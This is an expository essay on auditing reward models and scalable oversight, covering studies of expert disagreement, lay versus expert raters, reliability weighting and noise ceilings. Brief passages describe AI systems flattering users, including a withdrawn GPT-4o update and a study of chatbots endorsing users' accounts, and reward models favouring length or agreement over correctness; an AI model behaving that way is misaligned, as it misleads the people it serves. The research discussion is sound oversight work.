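In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether seeing other people's solutions and critiques makes judgment easier. The 32 annotators answered 66.3% of a set of high-school mathematics questions correctly on their own, 82.5% when they could compare two other people's solutions, and 90.6% when they also had two critiques of those solutions. A majority vote among five direct answers, which took about as much total effort as the stage with critiques, reached 81.8%. Combining several people's work therefore accounted for much of the improvement, but not all.

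Annotators benefited less consistently from AI-written material. On an English test above most annotators' level, their accuracy rose from 34.4% to 59.4% when they saw answers from a small Qwen model, and to 67.2% when they also saw its critiques. Accuracy fell to 64.1% when they also saw critiques of those critiques, slightly below the 64.8% the model itself scored at the previous stage.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had crowd workers check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 80.6% for the workers' majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, the workers were right on 71.3% and the fact-checker on 60.5%.

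The researchers then gave different workers different kinds of help with these harder sentences. Search results and quoted evidence raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. No other kind of help improved accuracy significantly, and workers shown the AI's reasoning and verdict tended to follow the verdict even when it was wrong. When the AI judged the sentences it was confident about and workers with evidence judged the rest, accuracy over the whole set was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when unassisted workers judged the rest.

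Practice may account for some of that difference, since the assisted workers took part later and some had done the task before. In a third round, the unassisted combination reached 90.3%, and evidence no longer brought a significant benefit. This is a reason to be cautious about applying the result to experts, who start with more skill and may need help only on points outside their knowledge.

Debate, in which AI systems argue for opposing answers, has produced mixed results. It did not help Jain and colleagues' workers, but in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% afterwards. A smaller rise on related subtopics was far from statistically significant.

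For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI and human reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Some praised the AI reviewers for inspecting the code behind a paper. One said a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code to find a problem that, if real, made the core data wrong. Expert panels can evidently miss errors through lack of effort as well as lack of knowledge. However, these are individual comments and don't measure accuracy. One scientist also checked an AI reviewer's criticisms with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, so that scientist's verdict on the reviewer depended partly on AI.

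OpenAI announced in 2024 that it was starting to integrate models like CriticGPT into its labelling. But Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". They describe a newer reviewer, trained as part of OpenAI's Codex coding models, which can read a whole project and run its code. Programmers at OpenAI change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This shows that the comments are often useful, but the share that are correct could be higher or lower, since programmers can accept a mistaken suggestion or ignore a sound one.

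Trębacz and colleagues deliberately let this reviewer miss some bugs in order to raise fewer false alarms. They weigh a comment's value like this:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment from the AI saves an expert 30 minutes, checking any comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment is then worth making if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being correct. In an audit, a missed error can hide a fault that the reward model will pass on to the policy, so finding it might be worth 90 minutes of an expert's time. The threshold then falls to 15%, and the experts will see many more false claims. An auditor could measure beforehand whether the experts can reject enough of them, using pairs of programs where tests have already shown which one works.

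## The case against a single expert standard

Using an expert panel to find the better of two answers, with or without an AI critic, assumes that experts who made no mistakes would choose the same one. The third view is that this assumption is false for some questions. Qualified people can read both answers, miss nothing, and still choose differently because they hold different principles about what a good answer should do.

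Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her family would be better off without her, and three psychiatrists compare two possible answers. In the first, the chatbot immediately gives her a crisis line and urges her to call. In the second, it asks what has happened, responds warmly, and mentions the crisis line at the end. Two of the psychiatrists choose the first answer because it does more to prevent immediate harm. The other chooses the second because a user who feels brushed off may close the chat and never ask for help again. A majority vote records the first answer as correct.

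If the same split occurs on 50 pairs, the third psychiatrist counts as wrong 50 times, and a reward model that always goes against her principle scores 100% on those pairs. Recruiting more psychiatrists would only show which principle more of them support. On this view, the audit should report the disagreement, because the developer has to decide which principle the chatbot will follow.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

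Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested how closely psychiatrists agree when rating AI answers about mental health. They wrote 90 prompts covering ten kinds of risk, such as supporting suicidal thoughts or colluding with delusions, and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the rubric together and discussing practice ratings, then scored all 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight factors without knowing which model had written them.

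The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variance in the scores that comes from differences between the answers:

ICC = V(answers) / (V(answers) + V(raters) + V(residual))

V(raters) is the variance from some raters being stricter than others. V(residual) is everything else, including variance from raters ranking the answers differently. The ICC is 1 if all raters give identical scores, and anything below 0.40 is poor under a common guideline. The factors' ICCs ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly an answer explains the AI's limits and when to see a professional) to 0.295 for active listening.

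Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the range of reliability to 0.223–0.556. By the Spearman–Brown formula, reaching 0.75 on boundaries would take about 32 psychiatrists. Their average would be repeatable, but it could still be a compromise that none of them would defend.

In interviews after the rating, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Psychiatrist A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and gave the highest scores overall. B cared most about empathy and practical next steps, because a cold answer may stop a person from seeking help. C emphasized the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot cannot know. They disagreed most about boundaries. C gave high marks only when an answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional, and gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers. A was satisfied if an answer suggested professional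 help and did not claim to be therapy.

Jafari and colleagues think both positions are defensible and doubt that more calibration would reconcile them. Longer discussion might make the psychiatrists conform to each other rather than judge independently, and to agree, A or C would have to give up a principle. Calibration also assumes that a correct answer exists, but B pointed out that no objective test can identify a good response.

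### How much of the disagreement is principle?

Experts can have a low ICC and still choose the same answers. Suppose A scores three answers 3, 4 and 5, and C scores them 1, 2 and 3. They would prefer the same answer in every pair, but the ICC is only 0.33 because C is two points stricter. A reward model learns only differences between scores, so a constant difference in strictness doesn't matter when auditing one. Strictness can't explain all of the results, though. On active listening, the psychiatrists' average scores were within 0.40 points of each other, and the ICC was still below 0.30.

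The scores for boundaries contain little information about preferences. When A gave a 4, C gave a 2 in 96% of cases, but C gave a 2 to 92% of all the answers, so the 96% figure is weak evidence that their preferences were opposed. If an auditor picked two answers at random, C would have scored both 2 about 85% of the time. The researchers released their ratings, and with four answers to each prompt, anyone could form 540 pairs and count how often the psychiatrists preferred the same answer.

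The ICC also depends on how much the answers vary in quality. If differences between answers contribute a variance of 0.1 and everything else contributes 0.4, the ICC is 0.2. Adding some terrible answers might raise the variance between answers to 0.6, which would raise the ICC to 0.6 even though the psychiatrists disagree exactly as much as before. In this study, the psychiatrists' average harm scores were between 3.9 and 4.8, where 5 is the safest, so they probably saw few terrible answers.

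The rubric was new and may have caused part of the disagreement over boundaries. An answer scores 2 if it has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, and 4 if it clearly states the AI's role and recommends professional care when needed. An answer with no disclaimer that doesn't overstep and sends the user to a doctor fits neither description. A and C may have scored such answers according to their principles, but a more precise rubric could have specified the score.

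The paper also describes C as seeing the most danger in the answers, because C gave the highest scores on the harm scales. But a 5 on those scales means no foreseeable harm, so if C used the rubric as written, C saw less harm in the answers than the other two raters did.

Only one psychiatrist represented each set of priorities, so the effect of the priorities cannot be separated from the effect of the individual. None of the psychiatrists scored an answer twice, so some of the disagreement between them may reflect inconsistency in each one's own scoring. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge the small panel, the new rubric and the single ratings, and claim only to have shown that disagreement this severe can occur.

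Clinicians have agreed with each other much more when using a more specific rubric. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, with three clinicians per conversation. The clinicians worked through 30 items about particular behaviors, such as whether the chatbot directly asked about suicidal thoughts. All three gave the same rating 74.7% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.77, compared with 0.147 over all factors in the psychiatrist study. The clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company behind the rubric, so their views may have been more alike.

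In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three psychiatrists used a written rubric to label suicide risk in 20 posts, and their labels never differed by more than one level on a four-level scale. But they were judging how much danger a person was in, not how a chatbot should respond.

These results are only partial evidence against the claim that calibration cannot help. Under the rubric that Bentley and colleagues used, a chatbot that never reminds the user it is an AI is "suboptimal" but has low potential for harm, which settles a question that divided A and C. Clinicians can apply that rule consistently whether or not they agree with it, because whoever wrote the rubric has already chosen between the principles. Even so, when two of the clinicians disagreed, the most common combination was "best practice" from one and "high potential for harm" from the other.

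### Disagreement outside psychiatry

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, separately imitate each of nine experts who had scored business proposals derived from patents. After fine-tuning on a few of an expert's scores, the model exactly matched that expert's score in 22% to 46% of cases, depending on the expert.

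If the experts were following rules they could state, telling the model those rules should have helped. Lin and colleagues tested this with model editing, which makes targeted changes to a model's weights. Adding an expert's stated criteria to their professional background lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts. But the experts wrote down their criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may have been rationalizing.

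The edited models were most accurate on technical validity (36%) and least accurate on innovativeness (4%). Lin and colleagues suggest that innovativeness is harder because it depends on outside knowledge and values, but the models reached 34% on market size, which also requires outside knowledge. An accuracy of 4% is worse than guessing on a ten-point scale. The models were probably wrong in a consistent direction, in which case the low score would be better evidence about the models than about the experts.

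Lin and colleagues also asked experts to rescore some proposals about three months later, a check that the psychiatrist study lacked. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. These percentages could come from a sample of just eight scores, so they are weak evidence of how inconsistent experts are, but they do show that experts don't always give the same score twice.

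In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked at the individual labels behind two public preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, half of the labels came from ordinary crowdworkers and half from workers with expertise in the subject, but the study's results combine the two groups. Annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories, allowing more than one cause per pair.

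| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref, % | HelpSteer2, % |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | 20 | 22 |
| Length and detail | 38 | 44 |
| Format | 20 | 32 |
| Aesthetic taste | 14 | 22 |
| Technical complexity | 10 | 10 |
| Safety | 16 | 0 |
| Statements about the model's capabilities | 4 | 4 |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5 | 4 |
| Two different refusals | 20 | 0 |
| Errors in an answer | 14 | 24 |

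For example, one user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server in the first person and the other displayed a command prompt, and either could be what the user wanted.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reward models distinguish these pairs from ones on which annotators agree. Ideally, a model would give two answers very different scores when annotators agree and similar scores when they split. The test measured how often a randomly chosen split pair had a smaller score difference than a randomly chosen agreed pair. For standard reward models, this happened between 40% and 49% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training them on every annotator's label instead of the majority's made little difference. A reward model can therefore score one answer just as far above the other when annotators are divided as when they are unanimous,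 and an audit against majority votes will not reveal this.

Even a perfectly fitted score difference cannot distinguish indifference from disagreement. The best-fitting difference is 0 both when ten doctors are indifferent between two answers and when five strongly prefer the first and five strongly prefer the second. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models that predict a distribution of scores for each answer. These models reached between 58% and 65% on the same test, and one type was as accurate as the standard models at predicting which answer people preferred.

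### Labels that are not stable preferences

The argument so far assumes that each label expresses a view the rater really holds. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should test this before deciding how to combine the labels. Survey research has long found that some people answer a question even when they have no opinion, and that others form one on the spot from whatever comes to mind.

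Researchers searched PRISM, a dataset of ratings from 1 to 100, for cases where the same person had rated the same answer more than once and the ratings differed by at least 15 points. They found 44. One annotator had rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. They classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, where the person seemed to have no real preference. Another 14 were constructed preferences. In one of these, an annotator gave ratings of 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like misreadings of the task, and only one reflected a genuine but unsettled view.

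These proportions describe only ratings that had already proved inconsistent, and the researchers inferred the causes from the content. The annotators also weren't domain experts. But an auditor can easily run the same test on an expert by showing them some of the same pairs again after a delay, with the two answers in the opposite order.

Suppose each psychiatrist makes the same choice 90% of the time on repeated pairs, but any two of them agree only 65% of the time. If they shared a standard and differed only through random slips, they should also agree with each other about 90% of the time. The 25-point gap must come from a more stable difference between them. They might still be reading the instructions differently rather than applying different principles because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, a person who consistently misreads a criterion will pass a consistency test. The auditor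 has to ask the experts how they understood each criterion.

### Separating facts from principles

Some disagreements do have a right answer. A doctor who prefers the friendly answer about ibuprofen because she has forgotten its interaction with lithium has made a mistake. Zhang and colleagues found that errors in an answer contributed to 14% to 24% of the split pairs, and the share may be higher in fields where answers contain more technical claims. Reporting such splits as differences of principle would hide errors by both the expert and the reward model.

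The auditor can therefore first ask what each expert's choice depends on, and check any factual claims against an agreed source or, for code, by running a test. Even in the dispute over boundaries, the auditor can check whether an answer reminds the user that it comes from an AI, though whether it should is a matter of principle. Some pairs will involve both facts and principles, for instance when one answer contains a small error and the other is cold. The auditor can score the error separately and still record which answer each expert prefers overall.

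### Reporting each expert separately

In a hypothetical audit, two reward models score 200 pairs of answers about mental health. In 80 pairs, one answer contains a factual error that decides which answer is better. Three psychiatrists, A, B and C, judge the other 120. They all agree on 60 pairs, while A is outvoted on 20, B on 10 and C on 30.

| Standard | Pairs | Model X agrees | Model Y agrees |
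|---|---|---|---|
| Checked facts | 80 | 72 (90%) | 60 (75%) |
| Psychiatrist A | 120 | 92 (77%) | 78 (65%) |
| Psychiatrist B | 120 | 82 (68%) | 88 (73%) |
| Psychiatrist C | 120 | 68 (57%) | 96 (80%) |
| Majority of the three | 120 | 82 (68%) | 94 (78%) |
| Pairs with a unanimous panel | 60 | 50 (83%) | 54 (90%) |

An audit that combined the checked facts with the majority votes would give both models 154 out of 200, or 77%. But model Y makes 20 factual errors to model X's 8, and the two models agree most with different psychiatrists. A and C agree with each other on only 70 of the 120 pairs, so no model could match both closely. The percentages for individual psychiatrists have margins of error of 7 to 9 points, so the evidence that X agrees more with A than with C is fairly convincing, but the evidence that it agrees more with A than with B is much less so.

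The report should also include each psychiatrist's standard, written down before the judging starts, and how often each psychiatrist made the same choice when shown a pair again. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that repeating even 5% of items would be informative, but here that would be six pairs, so a small audit needs to repeat a larger share.

The developer still has to choose. Jafari and colleagues suggest that the developer of a tool for a known setting, such as a crisis line, could give more weight to experts whose approach suits that setting. A general chatbot has no such setting, since the next user may be in danger or only curious. If model Y agrees with C, it may have learned C's principle or only C's personal taste. To find out which, the auditor would need several psychiatrists who share C's principle.

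## Whether non-experts reward fluent but wrong answers

The invented lithium example assumed that non-experts share a blind spot, which collecting more labels wouldn't fix. Real non-experts may share blind spots too, or their errors may be mostly random.

An auditor can distinguish random rater error from shared bias by collecting more votes on each pair. Suppose each rater independently picks the worse answer on 30% of pairs. A majority of three raters is then wrong on about 22% of pairs, a majority of nine on 10%, and a majority of twenty-five on less than 2%. If the lay majority still disagrees with the expert panel with many raters, the lay raters must share a reason for their choice, such as a missing fact or a preference for confident prose. Most comparisons of lay and expert judgment had other aims, so their evidence is less direct.

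### Medical answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 patient questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors reply, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians checked the AI answers and found 56% of them highly accurate. Then 96 online participants each read ten answers without knowing whether a doctor or GPT-3 had written them.

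| Answer | Called valid, % | Trustworthy (1–5) | Complete (1–5) | Understood (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95 | 4.26 | 4.03 | 4.58 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87 | 4.06 | 3.77 | 4.48 |
| Doctor | 81 | 3.85 | 3.55 | 3.97 |

Patients who accept 87% of the answers that physicians doubted are in some danger, but their ratings look less bad as training labels, because the accurate AI answers scored above the inaccurate ones in every column. A reward model with plenty of data can learn from a small tendency in the right direction. The study can't show how often a lay reader would pick the wrong one of two answers to the same question, because the accurate and inaccurate AI answers were to different questions. Some of the inaccurate answers may also have been only doubtful, since an answer could count as "low accuracy" if three of the four physicians said "maybe".

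The preference for AI over doctors isn't clearly a mistake either. Six other physicians, who didn't know the source of each answer, found no significant difference in accuracy between the two. Length doesn't explain the preference, since all three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words. But the doctors wrote less clearly. Participants reported understanding the doctors' answers least, and one reply about taping fingers is full of typos and half-finished sentences.

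*Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, which compared answers about inflammatory bowel disease, found a clearer conflict. Physicians judged the doctors' answers more accurate than ChatGPT's, while patients judged ChatGPT's more accurate. Purely random errors by patients would shrink the physicians' gap but not reverse it. Both gaps were small (roughly 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, converted from the test statistics), and neither group saw a significant difference in overall quality. A reward model trained on overall preferences might therefore learn little of the patients' error about accuracy.

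Experts also like the chatbot style. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, describes a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues in which clinicians, blind to the source, preferred ChatGPT's answers to physicians' in 78.6% of evaluations. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* found the same preference among online participants. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), participants rated language models' answers above therapists' on every quality, even when they had correctly identified which answers came from a model. So lay people's preference for a polished answer is not, on its own, evidence that they are making a mistake experts would avoid.

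This question is harder to study with models newer than GPT-3 and the 2023 version of ChatGPT. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and flagged hallucinations in fewer than 1% of each chatbot's answers. With so few wrong answers, a comparison can't show much about whether laypeople reward them. An auditor would have to search for pairs in which one answer contains a known error, or plant errors, as OpenAI's contractors did with code.

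### Legal advice and code

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers*, asked people in the UK how confident they would feel acting on legal advice. Three lawyers and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had answered the same 18 questions. Fifty participants who didn't know the source gave GPT-4o's advice 7.23 out of 9 and the lawyers' advice 6.74. A preregistered repeat with 78 people found a smaller gap, 7.08 to 6.82. Another 50 participants, who did know the source, rated the two about equally.

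Nobody checked whether the advice was correct, so the experiments measure trust, not error. In one published example, the council has rejected someone's plan for a metal fence, and GPT-4o advises complying and cites several sections of planning law. The lawyer replies that a fence needs no planning permission if it meets certain requirements, which limit its height but not its material or color, except in places such as conservation areas. If the lawyer is right, a reader who trusts GPT-4o may give up a fence that the law allows. Both answers cite legislation, and a rater who doesn't know the planning rules can't tell from the text which is right.

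*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023), the best-known study of code, found partly the opposite. Twelve programmers, 11 of them students, compared ChatGPT's answers with human answers from Stack Overflow. They could search documentation and run the code, and each got through about five questions in the 20 minutes allowed. They failed to recognize an incorrect answer 39% of the time, but they preferred the human answer 65% of the time and rated the human answers more correct, at 4.41 out of 5 compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT's.

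Of the ChatGPT answers that the programmers preferred, 77% were wrong. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly, so about 63% would have been wrong if the programmers had judged every question equally often and chosen at random. With so few choices, the difference between 63% and 77% could be chance. The study also found no significant link between missing an error and being unfamiliar with the topic, though 12 people are too few to rule one out.

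Researchers checked 517 answers from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and found errors in 52% of them. Later models make fewer obvious mistakes, but raters still miss some. For example, OpenAI's reviewers found serious problems in answers that contractors had called "flawless".

### Crowdworkers and experts on the same pairs

These studies all compare a few kinds of answer, while Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compares crowdworker and expert labels pair by pair. Jha uses MultiPref, a dataset whose crowdworkers and experts Zhang and colleagues had combined. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of its 10,461 pairs. On 2,885 pairs, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs and gave different verdicts on 23.6% when ties are counted.

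Random error could produce the 9.2% even if nothing about the answers systematically misled the crowd. Leaving ties aside, if every rater in both groups picked the wrong answer at random on 18% of pairs, both crowdworkers or both experts would sometimes be wrong together. The two groups would then choose opposite winners on about 9% of the pairs where each group was unanimous. An error rate of 18% isn't implausible, since it would make two experts disagree on about 30% of pairs, and in MultiPref they disagreed on 50% (counting ties).

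Jha's second dataset is another reason for caution. On 246 comparisons from MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, the benchmark's creators and a group of recruited experts chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time. These two qualified groups disagreed this way almost as often as crowdworkers and experts did, although the tasks and answers were different.

Jha also had three open-weight language models judge MultiPref pairs. All three agreed with the crowd more than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. This is better evidence of a shared tendency, because a model's choices can't predict purely random errors. It isn't conclusive, because a model would also agree more often with the crowd if crowdworkers were more consistent than experts. The models were also unreliable judges. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed between 24% and 45% of their choices, and the model least affected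 by order leaned least towards the crowd. Jha suggests, but could not test, that these models learned crowd preferences from their training data.

Both groups' labels ranked the six models in MultiPref in the same order, but this offers developers little reassurance. Averaging over thousands of pairs can cancel disagreements between the groups, while a reward model learns from the individual pairs. Jha also estimates that with ten models instead of six, switching groups would change the ranking 86% of the time.

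### Separating confidence, length and agreement

An auditor can look for what sways non-expert raters by splitting the pairs by a cue such as length, since overall disagreement rates don't show this. In a hypothetical audit, the expert panel prefers the longer answer on 500 pairs and the shorter on another 500. Non-experts disagree with the panel on 100 of the first group (20%) and 200 of the second (40%). Random errors would occur at about the same rate in both groups, so these raters seem to favor length. If the reward model's scores disagree with the panel on 15% and 45% of the same pairs, that would mean the model has learned the bias and made it stronger.

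Longer answers may differ from shorter ones in ways besides length, so editing a single answer gives a cleaner test. The auditor adds two sentences that repeat what the answer has already said and checks whether the reward model's score rises. This takes no new human judgments. The auditor can also show both versions to raters to see whether they prefer the longer one.

Criticism of length bias is mostly about reward models. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* reports that they often give more weight to an answer's length, or its agreement with the user, than to factual correctness, and attributes this to unreliable human labels. The evidence from raters is mixed. Wen and colleagues describe hurried raters as approving long answers, but Schneiders and colleagues' participants preferred GPT-4o's advice, which averaged 124 words, to the lawyers', which averaged 170. GPT-4o's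 language was harder to read by a standard index, and the researchers suspect that participants mistook complexity for quality. Length was a common cause of split votes in Zhang and colleagues' data, which suggests that raters differ in how long they want answers to be.

Assertiveness is harder to isolate, because confident answers are often fluent and detailed too. Wen and colleagues describe a bias toward assertive answers passing from hurried raters to the reward model. When Kabir and colleagues asked the programmers why they had missed errors, seven of the 12 mentioned ChatGPT's insightful-sounding explanations and thorough, readable solutions. An analysis of 2,000 pairs of answers found more confident wording in ChatGPT's answers than in the human ones, including promises such as "this will certainly fix it". But the programmers were explaining their mistakes afterwards, and they had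 not seen the same wrong answers in a hesitant tone. The edited-answer test would separate assertiveness from fluency and detail if the edit changed only the tone. Replacing "this will fix it" with "this might fix it" also changes the claim, so a rater who marks down the second version may be responding correctly to the weaker claim.

#### Agreement with the user

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied endorsement, a form of agreement that is easy to mistake for kindness. A response endorses when it accepts the user's account of events or her moral judgment of someone else. If a user writes that her sister ruined the holiday on purpose, agreeing that the sister meant it is endorsement, while sympathizing with the user for being upset is not. The researchers had GPT-5.6, a 2026 model, answer about 3,000 Reddit posts in three ways: with no instructions, as a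 close friend, and as a therapist. The friend versions endorsed more than the therapist versions.

The researchers then showed 94 US adults one post each, with its three answers in random order. Two clinically trained raters had separately judged many of the same answers. A behavior counts as present or absent only where both trained raters agreed. The table compares their verdict with that of the majority of the lay raters.

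| Behavior | Present cases that lay raters found, % | Absent cases that they called present, % | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting the user | 86 | 41 | 45 |
| Offering another view of events | 67 | 20 | 47 |
| Endorsing the user's view | 60 | 14 | 46 |

The last column shows that lay raters separated present from absent cases about equally well for all three behaviors. They missed 40% of the endorsements, the result Chi and colleagues emphasize, apparently because they were less willing to say that an answer endorsed anything. That figure comes from only 30 cases and has a margin of error of about 16 points. Trained raters also agreed less about endorsement (kappa 0.40) than about comfort (0.80).

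The helpfulness ratings matter more for a reward model. On a scale from 0 to 4, lay raters gave the friend versions 2.87 and the therapist versions 2.78, a difference that could easily be chance, so they neither clearly rewarded nor clearly penalized the extra endorsement. Such ratings would do little to train a reward model to prefer endorsement and nothing to train it to avoid endorsement. That could change when raters judge replies to themselves. These participants read answers to a stranger's post, whereas the users whose clicks trained the withdrawn GPT-4o update were the people being flattered. Endorsement can also be correct, since the sister may have done it on purpose.

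### Training on labels from unreliable raters

If some raters are less reliable than others, the training method can try to allow for it. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, add a number β to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(rater picks A over B) = sigmoid(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

β measures how reliably this rater judges this kind of comparison. In the lithium example, doctors' votes put answer A 2.2 points below B. A rater with β = 1 then picks A 10% of the time, like the doctors. With β = 0.2 the figure is 39%, and with β = 0 it is 50%, a coin toss. When training assigns a rater a low β, that rater's labels have less effect on the scores.

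Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested the idea with four simulated teachers, each reliable on a different part of a task. In one task, a simulated robot learning to walk scored 259 on average when the algorithm asked teachers at random, and 890 when it always asked the most reliable teacher for each comparison. However, the algorithm was given every teacher's β in advance, and the researchers note that β would have to be estimated for real people.

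The more serious problem is the assumption that a rater who knows less will choose more randomly. The non-experts in the lithium example picked A 77% of the time. If B is the better answer, that rate requires a β of about −0.55, which a method limited to zero or positive values can't produce. Suppose such a method estimates β separately for doctors and non-experts on questions about drug interactions. If there are more than about 2.4 non-expert votes for every doctor's vote, the best fit treats A as the better answer and the doctors' votes as guesses, even though only the doctors knew the answer.

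Allowing β to be negative lets the method reverse a rater's labels. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) lists the three options in its title and cites several papers that learn the scores and the raters' reliability together. But reversing the sign of every β and every score leaves all the predicted votes unchanged, so the votes alone can't determine which group's labels are reversed. The developer has to determine this some other way, for instance by assuming that most raters are right on most pairs or by adding some expert labels. β must also depend on the topic, because the same people who are wrong about lithium may be right about headaches.

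*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* takes a similar approach and adjusts the formula for how closely a rater's choice is expected to match what that rater actually values. In a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable, this produced reward models that gave more weight to factual accuracy. The adjustment requires a good estimate of what each rater knows.

### Where lay readers are the better judges

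When an answer is for lay readers, they are the natural reference standard for its clarity and tone. A doctor can judge whether the answer is correct, but she already knows what "contraindicated" means and can't easily tell whether a patient will. The discussion so far has treated lay raters as the likely source of error when the two groups disagree, but for clarity and tone we should question the experts' labels instead.

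Experts don't reliably predict these reactions. In the study of inflammatory bowel disease, physicians saw no difference in empathy between ChatGPT and the doctors, while patients found more emotional depth in the doctors' answers. *Clinical Performance and Communication Skills of ChatGPT Versus Physicians in Emergency Medicine* compared ChatGPT with physicians in examinations with a simulated patient. ChatGPT averaged 4.50 for empathy on the examination and the physicians 1.75. In the patient's survey, ChatGPT was only slightly ahead, and significantly so only on how much the consultation eased the patient's worries.

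Lay people don't always reward fluency alone. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a panel of patients rated replies to messages from people with cancer. When the replies gave general information, the panel trusted physicians and the chatbot about equally. When the replies concerned medical decisions, the panel rated 49% of the chatbot's as slightly trustworthy or worse, compared with 7% of the physicians', and found the chatbot's much less complete. These ratings can't confirm that the chatbot's decisions were medically worse.

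Readers can feel sure they understood an answer and be mistaken, so it is better to ask them what they would do next. After reading the shorter answer about lithium, a lay reader should say that she would not take the ibuprofen and would call her prescriber. If she says she would take a smaller dose, the answer has failed, even if she calls it clear and a doctor finds nothing wrong with it.

### Scoring correctness and communication separately

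An audit can respect both kinds of judgment by asking each group only about what it can judge. Experts choose the more correct answer or call a tie, ignoring style. Lay readers choose the clearer and more considerate answer, without being asked which is correct. The two groups work separately, and neither knows whether people or models wrote each answer. Hiding the source matters because Shekar and colleagues found that physicians who knew the source rated AI answers lower, and in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* participants found more empathy in replies they believed a physician had written.

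Suppose the auditor collects both judgments on 400 pairs of medical answers. The experts find a difference in correctness on 300 of them, and the reward model's scores divide like this:

| Which answer lay readers find better communicated | Pairs | Model prefers the more correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| The more correct one | 180 | 171 (95%) |
| The less correct one | 120 | 48 (40%) |
| All pairs with a difference in correctness | 300 | 219 (73%) |

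An audit that reported only the 73% would hide the model's preference for fluent but wrong answers. On the 120 pairs where good communication and correctness conflict, the model prefers the wrong answer more often than not, and with a margin of error of about 9 points, this is unlikely to be chance. The auditor can check which answers the non-experts originally chose on the same pairs. If they also chose the more correct answer only 40% of the time, the model probably learned the problem from them, but if they chose it 60% of the time, something in the training made it worse.

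In the other 100 pairs, both answers are equally correct, so the lay readers' choice can serve as the standard. A model that agrees with them on 85 of these pairs has learned something useful from non-expert labels, and retraining it only on experts' judgments of correctness could lose that. The developer shouldn't average the two results into one number, because a pleasant tone could then offset unsafe drug advice. A safer rule is to require a minimum level of correctness, especially on the conflicting pairs, and to compare communication only among the models that reach it.

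## The highest score a reward model can reach when experts disagree

When experts often disagree about which of two answers is more correct, no reward model can match all their choices. The highest agreement any scorer could reach with them is called the noise ceiling. If a reward model picks the more correct answer on 73% of pairs, an auditor needs to know the noise ceiling to tell whether that is poor or nearly as good as possible.

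### Calculating the ceiling

Suppose each label has two possible values, such as "met" and "not met", or "answer A" and "answer B". If 90% of qualified doctors would label an item "met", a scorer does best to answer "met" too, and it will then match a randomly chosen doctor 90% of the time. In general, if a share m of experts is on the more popular side of an item, the best possible agreement on that item is m. Two random experts disagree on it with probability

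d = 2m(1 − m), which gives m = (1 + √(1 − 2d)) / 2

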